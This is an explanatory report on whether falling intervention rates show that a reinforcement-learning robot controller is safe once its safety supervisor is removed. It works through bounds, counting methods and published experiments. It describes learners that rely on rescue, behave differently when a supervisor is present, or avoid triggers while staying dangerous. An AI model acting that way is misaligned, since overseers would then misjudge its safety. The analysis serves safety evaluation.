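# Does a falling intervention rate show that a reinforcement-learning agent has learned to be safe?

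## Safety supervisors in reinforcement learning and how their interventions are counted

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Because some errors can injure people or damage expensive hardware, engineers often add a second mechanism, or a person, that watches the learner and steps in when it is about to cause harm. This report calls any such mechanism or person a supervisor. An intervention is one occasion on which the supervisor replaces the learner's action or resets its state. Interventions often become rarer as training goes on. Whether this shows that the learner has become safe and no longer needs the supervisor depends on why they became rarer and on what was counted as an intervention.

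### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room with boxes on the floor. Its state is the information that determines its situation at a given moment, which here means its position, its speed and where the boxes are. At each time step it takes an action, such as moving a certain distance in a certain direction, and receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer the robot gets to the far door. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions. The robot learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one attempt at the crossing, which ends when the robot arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

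A reward for reaching the door does not forbid hitting a box on the way. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the usual remedy, the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost c to the reward r and puts a limit on it. The task is then to find the policy π that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

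where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. If a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0, an episode ends at the first collision and γ equals 1, the left side of the constraint is simply the probability of a collision per episode, and d is the probability that the designer will tolerate. This is a limit on an average. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with an instantaneous constraint, such as a minimum distance that a car must keep at every single step, and remark that such hard constraints are difficult for learning and often need an external mechanism to enforce them.

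That external mechanism is the supervisor, and it involves two sets of states that are easy to confuse. The unsafe set contains the actual failures, such as the robot touching a box. The trigger set contains the states, or state-action pairs, in which the supervisor intervenes, such as any position within 20 centimetres of a box. An intervention count records visits to the trigger set, but people care about visits to the unsafe set after training.

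### What a supervisor does when it intervenes

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides safety filters into three parts: a monitor, which computes a safety margin for the current state and possibly the proposed action; a fallback policy, which supplies a safe action; and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over. Most supervisors have these parts in some form.

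With a shield, the policy proposes a movement and the monitor computes the safety margin. If the margin is above a threshold, the movement goes ahead. Otherwise the shield blocks it and executes a fallback action, such as braking. Cao and colleagues point out that this gives the learner little information about how to avoid the next intervention. Once the shield has acted, the executed action no longer depends on the proposal, so proposing to graze a box and proposing to ram it lead to the same outcome.

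A projection filter changes the policy's proposed action as little as possible. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a control barrier function, a function B of the robot's position that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires B after the step to be at least ρ times B before the step, with ρ between 0 and 1, and picks the action nearest to the proposal that meets this condition. Suppose B is the distance to a safety line around a box, the robot is 0.5 metres from that line, and ρ is 0.8. After the step the robot must still be at least 0.4 metres away, so it can move at most 0.1 metres closer. If the policy proposes moving 0.25 metres straight towards the line, the filter cuts the movement to 0.1 metres. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines projection with a backup policy. It searches for the nearest action that a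 learned safety estimate certifies, and uses the backup policy if the search finds none.

A reset controller acts later in the chain. It lets the robot enter a trigger state and then moves it back to a safe place. The fourth kind of supervisor is a human operator, who takes the controls, steers the robot out of trouble and then returns control to it. The operator has no written trigger set and judges when to take over. That judgement varies with attention and with trust in the machine, so takeovers can become rarer because the operator has relaxed.

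### Why the supervisor may not stay

Some designs keep the safety filter on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trains and deploys a policy behind the same filter and proves that this does not reduce eventual performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* also keeps its filter at deployment. In such systems, the intervention rate is relevant to efficiency, meaning how often the robot brakes when a better plan would have made braking unnecessary. Because the filter stays on, there is no need to infer from the rate that the policy would be safe alone.

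Others have practical reasons to drop the supervisor. Yang and colleagues filter only in simulation because their humanoid robot's onboard computer has little time per step and its sensors give noisy estimates of its state. On a simulated four-legged robot, Cao and colleagues found that choosing an action took 8.9 milliseconds per step with a barrier-function filter, against 2.3 for the same learning algorithm without one. The control loop in that task runs 200 times a second, which leaves 5 milliseconds per step. A shield that swapped in a precomputed fallback needed only 0.65 milliseconds, partly because the fallback is a single quick matrix multiplication. Computing time is therefore a good argument against projection but a weak one against supervisors in general. The most obvious drawback is that of human supervision, since having an operator watch every robot all day defeats much of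 the purpose of automating it.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) define the problem so that no intervention is available once learning is over. Their example is motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions in a laboratory but isn't available outside it. They reason, sensibly, that if a safety controller were practical enough to use after training, engineers would probably make it part of the agent. They model training on a child learning to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and then with a parent running behind. An automatic teacher supervises the learner, which they call the student.

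The teacher has a fixed list of interventions. Each has a set of trigger states and, for each trigger state, a reset distribution over safe states. When the student enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it to a safe state drawn from that distribution, and the student continues from there. Otherwise, the student's environment behaves normally. The teacher needs no information about how to perform the task or what the student's reward is.

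The step into safety carries a reward of zero, so the student is not directly penalised for being rescued. Without further constraints, a robot could learn to drive at a box at full speed and rely on the teacher to put it down a metre short. Turchetta and colleagues therefore cap the expected number of visits to trigger states per episode, with a separate cap on visits to unsafe states, and their learning algorithm penalises the student for exceeding either. They prove that if the caps are tight enough, a student that respects them is also safe once the teacher has gone.

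The reset distribution matters as much as the triggers. In one environment, a grid of slippery ice with holes, the student moves in its chosen direction with probability 80 per cent and slides to either side with probability 10 per cent each. Two of the teacher's interventions are triggered in the same states, the squares next to the holes. The soft reset returns the student to the square it occupied one step earlier, and the hard reset sends it back to the start. The same number of interventions can therefore put very different pressure on the student, since it loses one step with each soft reset but the whole attempt with each hard reset. The teacher can also switch interventions as the student improves, which changes the meaning of the count partway through training.

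### Ways of counting

An intervention rate needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can determine whether the rate shows any improvement. In the invented figures below, the robot learned between the two blocks of training to drive more slowly and to take a route past fewer boxes.

| | Early block | Late block |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 | 100 |
| Steps | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Hazard encounters (robot comes within 1 metre of a box) | 100 | 50 |
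| Interventions | 40 | 20 |
| Episodes with at least one intervention | 25 | 20 |
| Interventions per step | 1% | 0.1% |
| Interventions per episode | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share of episodes with an intervention | 25% | 20% |
| Interventions per hazard encounter | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The intervention rate has fallen tenfold per step and halved per episode, but it has not changed per hazard encounter. When this robot comes near a box, the supervisor has to intervene as often as before. Avoiding boxes is a real gain only if the next room also offers a way round them. Counting per encounter requires someone to define an encounter independently of the supervisor's triggers, but it is the only measure in the table that distinguishes handling a hazard from not meeting one.

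The first-trigger probability refines the share of episodes with an intervention. It is the share of supervised episodes with at least one intervention before any failure, so it leaves out repeated interventions. After a soft reset, the robot may set off the same trigger five times in a row, and what happens after the first intervention depends on the supervisor as well as the policy.

For a projection filter, one can also measure the size of each correction, which is the distance between the proposed and executed actions. This separates small violations from large ones, whereas a yes-or-no count would wrongly rank a policy that always exceeds the limit by a centimetre as worse than one that occasionally exceeds it by half a metre. One can also examine the proposed actions before they are filtered. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026),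 which studies policies that fly through narrow mazes, reports the fraction of proposed accelerations outside the safe region at successive stages of training, with the policy's weights held fixed during each flight.

All of these counts assume that there is a definite moment at which the supervisor intervenes. In the system of Cao and colleagues, AutoSafe, there mostly is not. The executed action is a blend,

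executed action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action,

and the weight λ rises smoothly from 0 deep inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. A yes-or-no counter would register an intervention at practically every step of a perfectly calm run. The natural substitute is the average of λ, and Cao and colleagues do track it. In their experiment on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, λ fell over time, and they take this as a sign that the policy relied less on the safe controller as it learned safer and more effective behaviour.

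But λ depends on a second quantity besides the safety margin. With Δ for the margin, scaled so that it is 1 in the clearly safe interior and 0 at the boundary, the formula is

λ = (exp(p(1 − Δ)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1),

where p, the sharpness, is itself learned, jointly with the policy and for the sake of reward. Halfway to the boundary, at Δ = 0.5, a sharpness of 1 gives λ = 0.38 and a sharpness of 10 gives λ = 0.007. The robot is in the same place, in the same danger, and the measured reliance on the supervisor has dropped by a factor of more than fifty. Cao and colleagues themselves show p rising in simulation and lowering λ at unchanged states. A falling average therefore mixes a change in the learner with a change in the supervisor. To separate them one could recompute λ with p held constant, or count only the occasions when the monitor detects an imminent violation and the system sets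 λ to 1 outright.

### From fewer corrections to a safe policy

Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) give a clear recent example of the inference in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*. Their simulated car drifts (slides sideways under control) along a curved track. The learner proposes a curvature for the car to follow and an estimate of the road's friction. A predictive safety filter predicts the car's path ten points ahead and adjusts the curvature to keep that path within 1.5 metres of the reference line. A conventional controller then drives the car.

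The evidence about learning comes from three training episodes, plotted with the proposed and corrected curvature side by side. In the early episode, the filter makes heavy adjustments, and the car still strays so far that the episode ends prematurely. In the middle one, the filter makes fewer corrections and the car drives for longer. In the late one, the proposals are smoother and the filter changes them little. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shrinking adjustments to the agent's improved ability to generate safe actions by itself. They later suggest that the filter could be omitted after sufficient training to save computation where time is critical.

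That may be true of their car, but the plots support it less strongly than they appear to, because at least two other things would shrink the gap between the curves. The filter's objective penalises changes in curvature as well as departures from the proposal, so part of each correction may be smoothing a jagged proposal rather than making a dangerous one safe. The learner also adds random noise to its actions to explore, with a standard deviation that starts at 0.2 and decays at a rate of 5 in a million. If the decay applies at every step, a full run of 3,000 episodes of 180 steps would cut the noise to about 7 per cent of its initial size. If the plotted proposals include that noise, the corrections would shrink somewhat even if the underlying policy didn't change.

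A direct test would be to take the policy that trained with the filter, switch the filter off and let it drive. Zhou and colleagues report no such run. They compare their planner with two versions that have no filter, and it beats the closer of the two by 26 per cent in average sideways deviation, but those versions also trained without one. Because training and driving conditions change together, the comparison cannot separate what the policy learned from what the filter contributed during driving. The tests on three unfamiliar tracks use the planner with the filter. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* has a design that would separate these effects, in which policies trained with and without the safety layer are each flown both with it active and with it bypassed.

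### Internalised safety

Yang and colleagues refer to a policy that internalises safety, a phrase that needs a checkable definition. Internalised safety here means a low unsupervised failure rate, over a stated range of hazards, produced by the learner's own policy. The unsupervised failure rate is the share of episodes that end in the unsafe set when the supervisor is absent. The definition includes the range of hazards because a robot that avoids cardboard boxes may still drive into a glass door. A system like AutoSafe with its blending active does not meet the definition, however well it performs, because a certified controller still supplies part of the action.

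In a rival usage, safety is internalised when the policy itself proposes safe actions, so that a filter would have nothing to correct. Yang and colleagues use the phrase to cover both ideas, since their policy learns to propose actions that satisfy the barrier condition and then runs without the filter. But a policy can meet one criterion without meeting the other. In the earlier example, the filter allowed an approach of 0.1 metres. A robot that proposes 0.15 and then turns away in time breaks the barrier condition on every crossing without ever touching a box. More worryingly, a policy may make acceptable proposals in every state it visits under supervision but fail on its own, because the supervisor had been keeping it out of the states where its proposals are bad.

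## When a low intervention rate does limit failures without the supervisor

If a trained policy is frozen so that it stops learning, then run many times with the supervisor and many times without, the two sets of runs are alike until the supervisor first has reason to act. The robot starts from the same range of positions, the policy proposes the same actions with the same probabilities, and the robot carries them out. The sets diverge only at the first trigger, because the supervisor steps in during just one of them. Records made under supervision therefore contain information about what the policy would do alone, and a short calculation gives the amount.

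### Splitting an episode at its first trigger

Without a supervisor, the robot enters the trigger set before any failure in a fraction I of episodes, called the first-trigger probability. (For a shield, whose trigger set consists of state-action pairs, entering it means that the policy proposes an action the shield would have blocked.) This probability is the same with a supervisor, because the runs have the same distribution until the robot first enters the set. Of these episodes without a supervisor, a fraction h, called the unrescued failure probability, end in failure.

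The remaining failures have no trigger before them. Their share of all episodes is the missed-failure probability, m. Every failure either follows a trigger or doesn't, so the unsupervised failure rate F is

F = I × h + m.

Supervised episodes reveal I: count the episodes with an intervention before any failure. They also reveal m, since an episode that fails without a trigger runs the same course whether or not a supervisor is present. They cannot reveal h, because the supervisor steps in at exactly the moment when h would start to matter. But h is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so

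F ≤ I + m.

If a frozen policy triggers the supervisor in 2 episodes out of 1,000 and fails without a trigger in 1 out of 1,000, then on its own it would fail in at most 3 out of 1,000, apart from sampling error in the two counts. This limit doesn't depend on how badly the policy would behave after a trigger, how it works, or how it was trained, so it applies even to a neural network that nobody understands.

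The inequality limits the level of F, and that limit is low only if I is low in absolute terms. In the room-crossing example, the share of episodes with an intervention fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even if no failure came without a trigger, the 20 per cent figure guarantees only that the robot would crash in at most one crossing in five without the supervisor.

Showing an improvement is harder still. From supervised records alone, F can lie anywhere between m and I + m, so we can prove that a later policy is safer than an earlier one only if the later I + m is below the earlier m. If the earlier policy had no missed failures, as one hopes under good supervision, a fall in interventions can prove only that the upper limit on F has fallen, not that F itself has.

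### What the inequality requires

The policy must behave the same way with and without the supervisor. It may not if its inputs include a signal that the safety filter is on, or a camera image that shows the operator standing by. The frozen policy must also be the one deployed, with the same amount of random exploration. An intervention rate averaged over the last thousand training episodes combines results from a thousand slightly different policies, of which only the last is a candidate for deployment.

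Start states and dynamics must also match between training and deployment. Suppose a reset controller moves the robot to a clear patch of floor and the engineers log what follows as a new episode. Many episodes then begin in places the supervisor chose for being safe, whereas the deployed robot will always begin at the door. A supervisor can also change the dynamics before it intervenes. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the student's environment behaves normally outside the trigger states, but the training wheels in their bicycle analogy would not quite satisfy this, because they change how the bicycle leans well before the child is about to fall.

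Someone must also record failures independently of the supervisor. If the only collision detector is the distance sensor that triggers interventions, an object the sensor misses produces neither an intervention nor a recorded failure, so m appears to be zero.

Finally, I counts each episode at most once, at the first intervention. Many published intervention rates are defined differently. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the rate as the probability that the policy proposes an action the shield does not permit, averaged over the states that the shielded policy visits. This is a reasonable way to measure disagreement between the policy and the shield, as the paper intends, but it does not give a limit on F, because after the first intervention the shield leads the policy to states that it might never have reached alone.

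Counting interventions per step also makes them look rarer than they are per episode, which is the rate that matters here. Suppose the intervention rate is 0.1 per cent per step and steps are independent. The probability that a 1,000-step episode contains no intervention is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. About 63 per cent of episodes therefore contain at least one, and the inequality allows the policy alone to fail in up to 63 per cent of episodes plus m. To bring I down to 1 per cent, the rate would have to be about one intervention per 100,000 steps. Independence is often a poor assumption, since interventions tend to cluster. If they always came in bursts of ten, the same 0.1 per cent per step would affect at most 10 per cent of episodes. The per-step rate is the same in both cases, so a log of episodes is needed to tell them apart.

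The length of the run also matters for reward. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) analyses a shield that changes actions only in states without a safety certificate, so the shielded and unshielded policies can differ in total reward only through visits to those states. The reward lost by using the shield is at most the number of steps, times a bound on how often the unshielded policy is in such states, times the maximum reward. As with failures, even infrequent visits can add up to a large difference over a long run.

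Supervisors that assess risk one action at a time have a related weakness. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which the chance of reaching a bad state should not exceed 10 per cent. A standard probabilistic shield permits one action in the first state and another in the next, but a policy that takes both exceeds the limit. The shield blocks neither action, so the excess adds to m but not to the intervention count. This can become serious over long episodes. If a shield permits actions that each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, a policy that takes 1,000 of them in a row fails in about 9.5 per cent of episodes, and the shield never intervenes.

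### Fewer interventions, more danger

The following invented figures describe two frozen versions of the room-crossing robot, one from early in training and one from late.

| | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|
| First-trigger probability, I | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Unrescued failure probability, h | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Missed-failure probability, m | 0 | 0.08 |
| Unsupervised failure rate, F = I × h + m | 0.10 | 0.125 |
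| Upper limit on F, I + m | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The early robot is slow and clumsy. In 400 of 1,000 crossings it comes close enough to a box to trigger the supervisor, but without the supervisor it would usually be slow enough to turn away by itself, and would collide in only 100. The late robot is fast and takes a route that mostly keeps clear of the boxes. It triggers the supervisor in just 50 crossings, but it is going too fast to stop by itself and would crash in 45 of them. In another 80, it drives into a glass door that the supervisor's sensor does not detect. Interventions have fallen by a factor of eight, but without the supervisor the robot would crash in 125 crossings instead of 100.

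The inequality holds in both columns. The upper limit on F fell from 0.40 to 0.13, while F itself rose. It would be a mistake to look only at interventions, assume that m was still zero, and promise a failure rate of no more than 5 per cent.

Most of the harm here comes from m. Without the glass door, the late policy would fail in 4.5 per cent of crossings, less than half the early rate, even though it is much worse at saving itself once it gets into trouble. No increase in h could have raised that rate above 5 per cent. The increase in m would also have been visible during supervised runs, as 80 collisions with the door, if somebody was recording collisions, whereas the increase in h would not have been visible at all.

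### Caps on interventions in curriculum induction

Turchetta and colleagues build the inequality into training. In their original problem, the student must not enter the unsafe set more than κ times per episode on average. Since a failure ends the episode, κ is simply a limit on the probability of failure. Write τ for the teacher's cap on expected visits to trigger states and κ′ for its cap on expected visits to unsafe states (their notation is κ with an index for the intervention). Their Proposition 1 states that if

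τ + κ′ ≤ κ,

then every policy that respects the teacher's two caps also respects the original limit once the teacher has gone.

The proof cuts each trajectory at its first trigger. The part before the cut has the same probability with and without the teacher. The expected number of trigger visits is at least the probability of having one, so I is at most τ. Failures with no preceding trigger are equally likely with and without the teacher, so m is at most κ′. Turchetta and colleagues then assume the worst case after the cut, in which every triggered episode ends in failure (h = 1). Together, these give F ≤ I + m ≤ τ + κ′ ≤ κ.

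If one failure in 100 episodes is tolerable, the teacher could allow an average of 0.008 trigger visits and 0.002 failures per episode. These caps are strict, and stricter than they have to be for the argument to hold, because repeated triggers within an episode count towards the cap on trigger visits but not towards I. In their ice-grid experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set τ to 0.1 for the soft resets and to 0 for the hard reset. With τ at 0.1, the proposition can at best guarantee a failure rate of at most 10 per cent.

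The caps apply to the true averages of a particular policy, so a downward trend in the training log doesn't satisfy them. The learning algorithm also has to find a policy that meets the caps, and Turchetta and colleagues assume that it will, given enough training under at least one of the interventions.

Proposition 2 concerns safety while the student is learning. It requires that the trigger set contain the whole unsafe set, and that no single step from outside the trigger set can end in an unsafe state. The student therefore cannot reach an unsafe state without first triggering an intervention. Under the same condition, m is zero, so the first-trigger probability alone is an upper limit on F.

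On the ice grid, the squares next to a hole are enough to surround it, because the student moves one square at a time. For the wheeled robot with its 20-centimetre margin, the condition depends on speed. If the supervisor checks the robot's position ten times a second and the robot drives at 2.5 metres per second, it covers 25 centimetres between checks. It can be 22 centimetres from a box at one check, outside the trigger set, and hit the box before the next. An early policy that drives too slowly to cross the margin between checks would produce a supervised record with no missed failures. The margin would look adequate, but it could fail once the policy learned to drive faster. Turchetta and colleagues assume the condition in their analysis but acknowledge that it can fail in practice. In their lunar-landing simulation, the supervised students still had a few failures each during training.

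### The guarantee for SAILR

Turchetta and colleagues take the list of interventions as given. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, show how to construct a trigger set that supports a guarantee about the policy alone. Their method, SAILR, starts from a backup policy μ that is reasonably safe from the usual start states, such as one that brakes to a halt. It also needs an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of failure if the robot takes action a in state s and μ drives from then on. Write Q̄(s, μ) for the estimated risk if μ takes over immediately. The supervisor intervenes when

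Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

that is, when the proposed action would add more than η to the risk of handing over at once. If handing over carries a risk of 1 per cent, the proposed action 4 per cent, and η is 0.02, the supervisor blocks the action.

The rule compares two risks because a supervisor with a fixed risk limit would block everything the learner tried in states where even the backup policy would probably crash. SAILR's rule always permits at least one action, the one with the lowest estimated risk. Wagener and colleagues call a trigger set with this property "partial".

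After an intervention, the backup policy controls the real robot, but the learning algorithm's data shows the episode ending at the trigger, with a penalty of −1 and no further reward. This altered task is the surrogate problem. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a failure earns 0, so in the surrogate problem an intervention is worse than a failure. This treatment is far harsher than the soft reset on the ice grid. The surrogate problem and the real one are identical up to the first trigger, so supervised runs supply all the data the algorithm needs, and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm will work.

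Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy for the surrogate problem never triggers the supervisor, provided that the trigger set is partial. Their counterexample without this condition is a robot that can choose a path worth nothing or a path worth 1 that leads to a state where every action triggers an intervention. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a penalty of −1, the second path is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the robot takes it and the supervisor has to intervene every time. Without the supervisor, the robot enters the unsafe set every time. A larger penalty fixes this case, but the problem returns if the intervention comes late enough. For example, a penalty of −5 that arrives 200 steps later has a discounted value of only about −0.67, so the path is again worth taking.

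The guarantee also requires the risk estimate to be consistent over time, a property that Wagener and colleagues call σ-admissibility. The estimate must lie between 0 and γ, and for every safe state and every action it must satisfy

Q̄(s, a) + σ ≥ c(s, a) + γ × E[Q̄(s′, μ)],

where s′ is the next state and c is the cost, which is 1 on entering the unsafe set and 0 otherwise. In words, the risk estimated now may fall short of the discounted risk estimated one step later by at most σ. If an action has an estimated risk of 1 per cent but leads to states with an average estimated risk of 5 per cent, then with γ at 0.99 the shortfall is about 0.04, and σ has to be at least that large. When σ is 0, the estimate never understates the backup policy's true discounted risk. When σ is positive, it can understate that risk by up to σ/(1 − γ).

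Theorem 1 then limits the failures of the learned policy after the supervisor has gone:

discounted failure probability ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Q̄(start, μ) is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start states, so a poor backup policy weakens the guarantee. The middle term adds up the risk the supervisor allows at each step, made up of the tolerance η and the estimation slack σ, over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The last term, ε, is how far the learned policy's total reward falls short of the best possible in the surrogate problem. Each trigger lowers the total reward by at least one unit, so the policy's discounted first-trigger probability is at most ε.

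Wagener and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure as F ≤ I + m. The failure probability without the supervisor is at most the probability of a trigger plus the failure probability with the supervisor. The failure probability with the supervisor replaces m, and is somewhat looser because it includes failures that follow an unsuccessful rescue as well as all missed failures. The first two terms of Theorem 1 limit the failure probability with the supervisor, and ε limits the probability of a trigger. Nobody knows ε in practice, because the best possible policy is unknown, but one can measure how often the frozen policy triggers the supervisor and use that instead.

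The theorem's bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ at 0.99, its middle term is 100 times σ + η. Wagener and colleagues set η to 0.08 in one version of their point-robot experiment, which simulates a vehicle following a circular path, and to 0.2 for a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. These settings make the term at least 8 and at least 20, respectively. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information in either case. A tighter inequality in their proof gives 0.89 and 0.95 for the same settings, which is still not much use, even with a flawless backup policy and σ at 0. Other versions of the point-robot experiment set η to 0, but σ would then have to be below 0.0001 to keep the term under 1 per cent, which would be hard to achieve with a learned or modelled risk estimate.

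Theorem 1 also assumes a penalty of −1. With another penalty, the last term becomes ε divided by the penalty's absolute value, so the −0.1 used in the half-cheetah experiments makes that term ten times larger. Several of the policies were still safe in simulation without the supervisor. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why the design works than as a guarantee that any particular robot is safe.

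Discounting also makes the left side of the theorem differ from F. The left side is a weighted average of the probabilities of failing within one step, two steps and so on, where each weight is γ times the previous one. A policy that always crashed at step 1,000 would have a discounted failure probability of about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99, but its F would be 1 for episodes longer than that. Limiting failures per episode requires the undiscounted version, which the proof also contains. For any fixed number of steps, the probability of failure without the supervisor is at most the probability of failure with it plus the probability of a trigger.

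The other half of Theorem 1 limits how much safety can reduce performance. The learned policy can fall short of the best safe policy by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the supervisor would have interrupted that best policy, plus ε. An overcautious supervisor can therefore produce a policy that never triggers an intervention but accomplishes little.

Most shields and filters protect the combined system of policy and filter but don't guarantee how the policy will behave once the filter is removed. In slides on SAILR, Wagener and colleagues list the lack of any guarantee about the policy alone as a drawback of earlier intervention methods. That is slightly too broad, since Proposition 1 of Turchetta and colleagues is such a guarantee.

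### A guarantee that does not count interventions

A guarantee can also be based on the training loss rather than a low intervention rate. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains a policy for several robots towards safe target actions and then runs it without a filter. Its proof relates the training loss to the error in the policy's actions, that error to the amount by which the actions violate a barrier condition, and that violation to the probability of a collision.

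SAILR's middle term grows with the horizon, but errors do not accumulate here because the barrier condition keeps pulling the robot back. In the earlier barrier example, at least 80 per cent of the distance to the safety line had to remain after each step. If the policy oversteps this condition by at most 1 centimetre each time, the robot can never end up more than 5 centimetres beyond the line (1 centimetre divided by 0.2), however long it drives. Only a sustained run of larger errors would take it further.

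The proof also requires training to match deployment, in the sense that the deployed policy must not visit any region of states far more often than that region appears in the training data. A small average error over the training data does little to limit failures if the policy mostly visits other states when it runs without the supervisor.

### Where the inference can break

F describes what happens without a supervisor, so it does not depend on the trigger set. Making the supervisor less strict therefore moves failures from I × h into m and leaves the total unchanged. The intervention rate falls, but the policy is as dangerous as before. The same happens when an operator relaxes and takes over less often.

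A learner that relies on being rescued has a high h. The inequality still holds, because it allows for an h of 1, but the true failure rate is then not well below the intervention rate, contrary to the common hope. The other problems affect m or one of the conditions under which supervised episodes are informative.

| What goes wrong | Term or condition affected |
|---|---|
| The learner relies on being rescued | h is close to 1, so F is close to I + m |
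| The learner behaves differently when the supervisor is present | The policy is not the same in both settings, so I and m from supervised runs do not apply |
| The learner avoids the triggers but not the danger | I falls and m rises |
| The danger lies where the supervisor does not detect it | m is above zero, and appears to be zero if only the supervisor records failures |
| The supervisor becomes less strict | I falls, m rises and F stays the same |
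| Deployment brings new layouts or hazards | Start states or dynamics differ, so I, h and m can all change |
| The reported rate is per step or per state | The rate is not I, and a low value is compatible with a high I |

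## What happened in experiments when the supervisor was removed

Measuring h, the chance of failure once a policy reaches a trigger and nobody steps in, requires switching the supervisor off and letting the episodes run. Zhou and colleagues did not do this with their drifting car, but other groups have done it with simulated robots, drones and spacecraft. Some of the resulting policies did almost as well alone as under supervision, while others could barely function. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether training penalized the learner for being corrected.

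### Why a bad proposal can cost nothing

Under a projection filter, the policy proposes one action, the filter may execute another, and the reward depends on the executed action. The robot in the earlier example is half a metre from the safety line around a box and can move at most 0.1 metres closer in one step. Whether the policy proposes 0.15 metres or 0.4 metres, the filter executes 0.1. Both proposals lead to the same position and the same reward, so nothing in the robot's experience favours the smaller one.

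Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. In each state, the safe actions form a region, and the filter moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest point of that region. It therefore turns all unsafe proposals on a line at right angles to the region's edge into the same action, but preserves differences along the edge. If the robot proposes to move 0.25 metres towards the line and 0.05 metres to the left, the filter reduces the forward movement to 0.1 metres and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. The learner can discover that left is better than right, but not that 0.25 metres is too far.

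Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include a critic, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, and shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Markgraf and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposal that the filter turns into the same action, so its estimates give no direction for updating the policy among those proposals. In a demonstration with a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in one fixed state, the policy's proposal was still outside the safe region after 50 updates, and the filtered action was still not the best one. The problem may be smaller with an inaccurate critic, because its estimates for those proposals are not exactly equal.

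Longer training does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of their proofs, Markgraf and colleagues use the fact that a safe action earns the same return no matter which proposal the filter turned into it. A policy that always proposes to ram the box can therefore be optimal if the filter turns each attempt into the best safe movement.

Random exploration can even make unsafe proposals earn more reward than safe ones. Suppose the largest safe movement towards the line is 0.1 metres, and exploration shifts every proposal by 0.05 metres up or down with equal probability. A policy that aims for 0.1 proposes 0.05 or 0.15, and the filter executes 0.05 or 0.1, which averages 0.075. A policy that aims for 0.4 proposes 0.35 or 0.45, and the filter reduces both to 0.1. If progress towards the line earns reward, the policy that aims for 0.4 earns more.

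### Penalties on corrections

The common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. A typical version is

penalised reward = reward − w × (distance between proposed and executed action)²,

where w sets the strength. With w at 10, the robot pays 0.025 for proposing 0.15 metres and 0.9 for proposing 0.4, so the learning algorithm can now tell the two apart. Because the critic also adds up future penalties, the policy has a reason to avoid situations that will lead to corrections later. Markgraf and colleagues compare this with a penalty that acts only on the current action, outside the reward. That version can bring proposals to the edge of the safe region but cannot push them further in, which leaves little margin for error if someone later removes the filter.

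Yang and colleagues use a more elaborate penalty, based on their barrier function B, which falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. Their filter works with velocities. It requires ∇B · v + αB to be at least zero, where v is the proposed velocity, ∇B · v is the rate at which B would change, and α sets how fast the robot can approach the edge. The learner receives the extra reward

min(∇B · v + αB, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1,

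where v_safe is the velocity after filtering. The first term is zero if the proposal meets the requirement, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The remaining part is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows, with σ setting how quickly.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from the line and α is 2 per second, so it can approach at up to 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second, the first term of the penalty is −0.5. The filter corrects the speed by 0.5, and with σ at 0.5 the rest of the penalty is about −0.63. Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100 in their navigation task, which would make the penalty about 113 for this single step. The penalty for hitting an obstacle is 1. The learner therefore has a much stronger direct incentive to make proposals the filter accepts than to avoid collisions.

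A penalty doesn't always reduce the number of interventions. Markgraf and colleagues report counts, apparently per episode, for several tasks and penalty weights. With one learning algorithm, TD3, the average for the quadrotor fell from 194 without a penalty to 46 at the largest weight. For a system that controls a building's battery and heat pump, it fell from 17 to zero at a weight of 1, but the total reward worsened from −16.1 to −23.1. For a robot that must get around obstacles to reach a goal, the average rose from 84 to 97 at the largest weight. With another algorithm, A2C, the robot's count rose from 57 to exactly 100 in every test, which suggests an intervention at every step.

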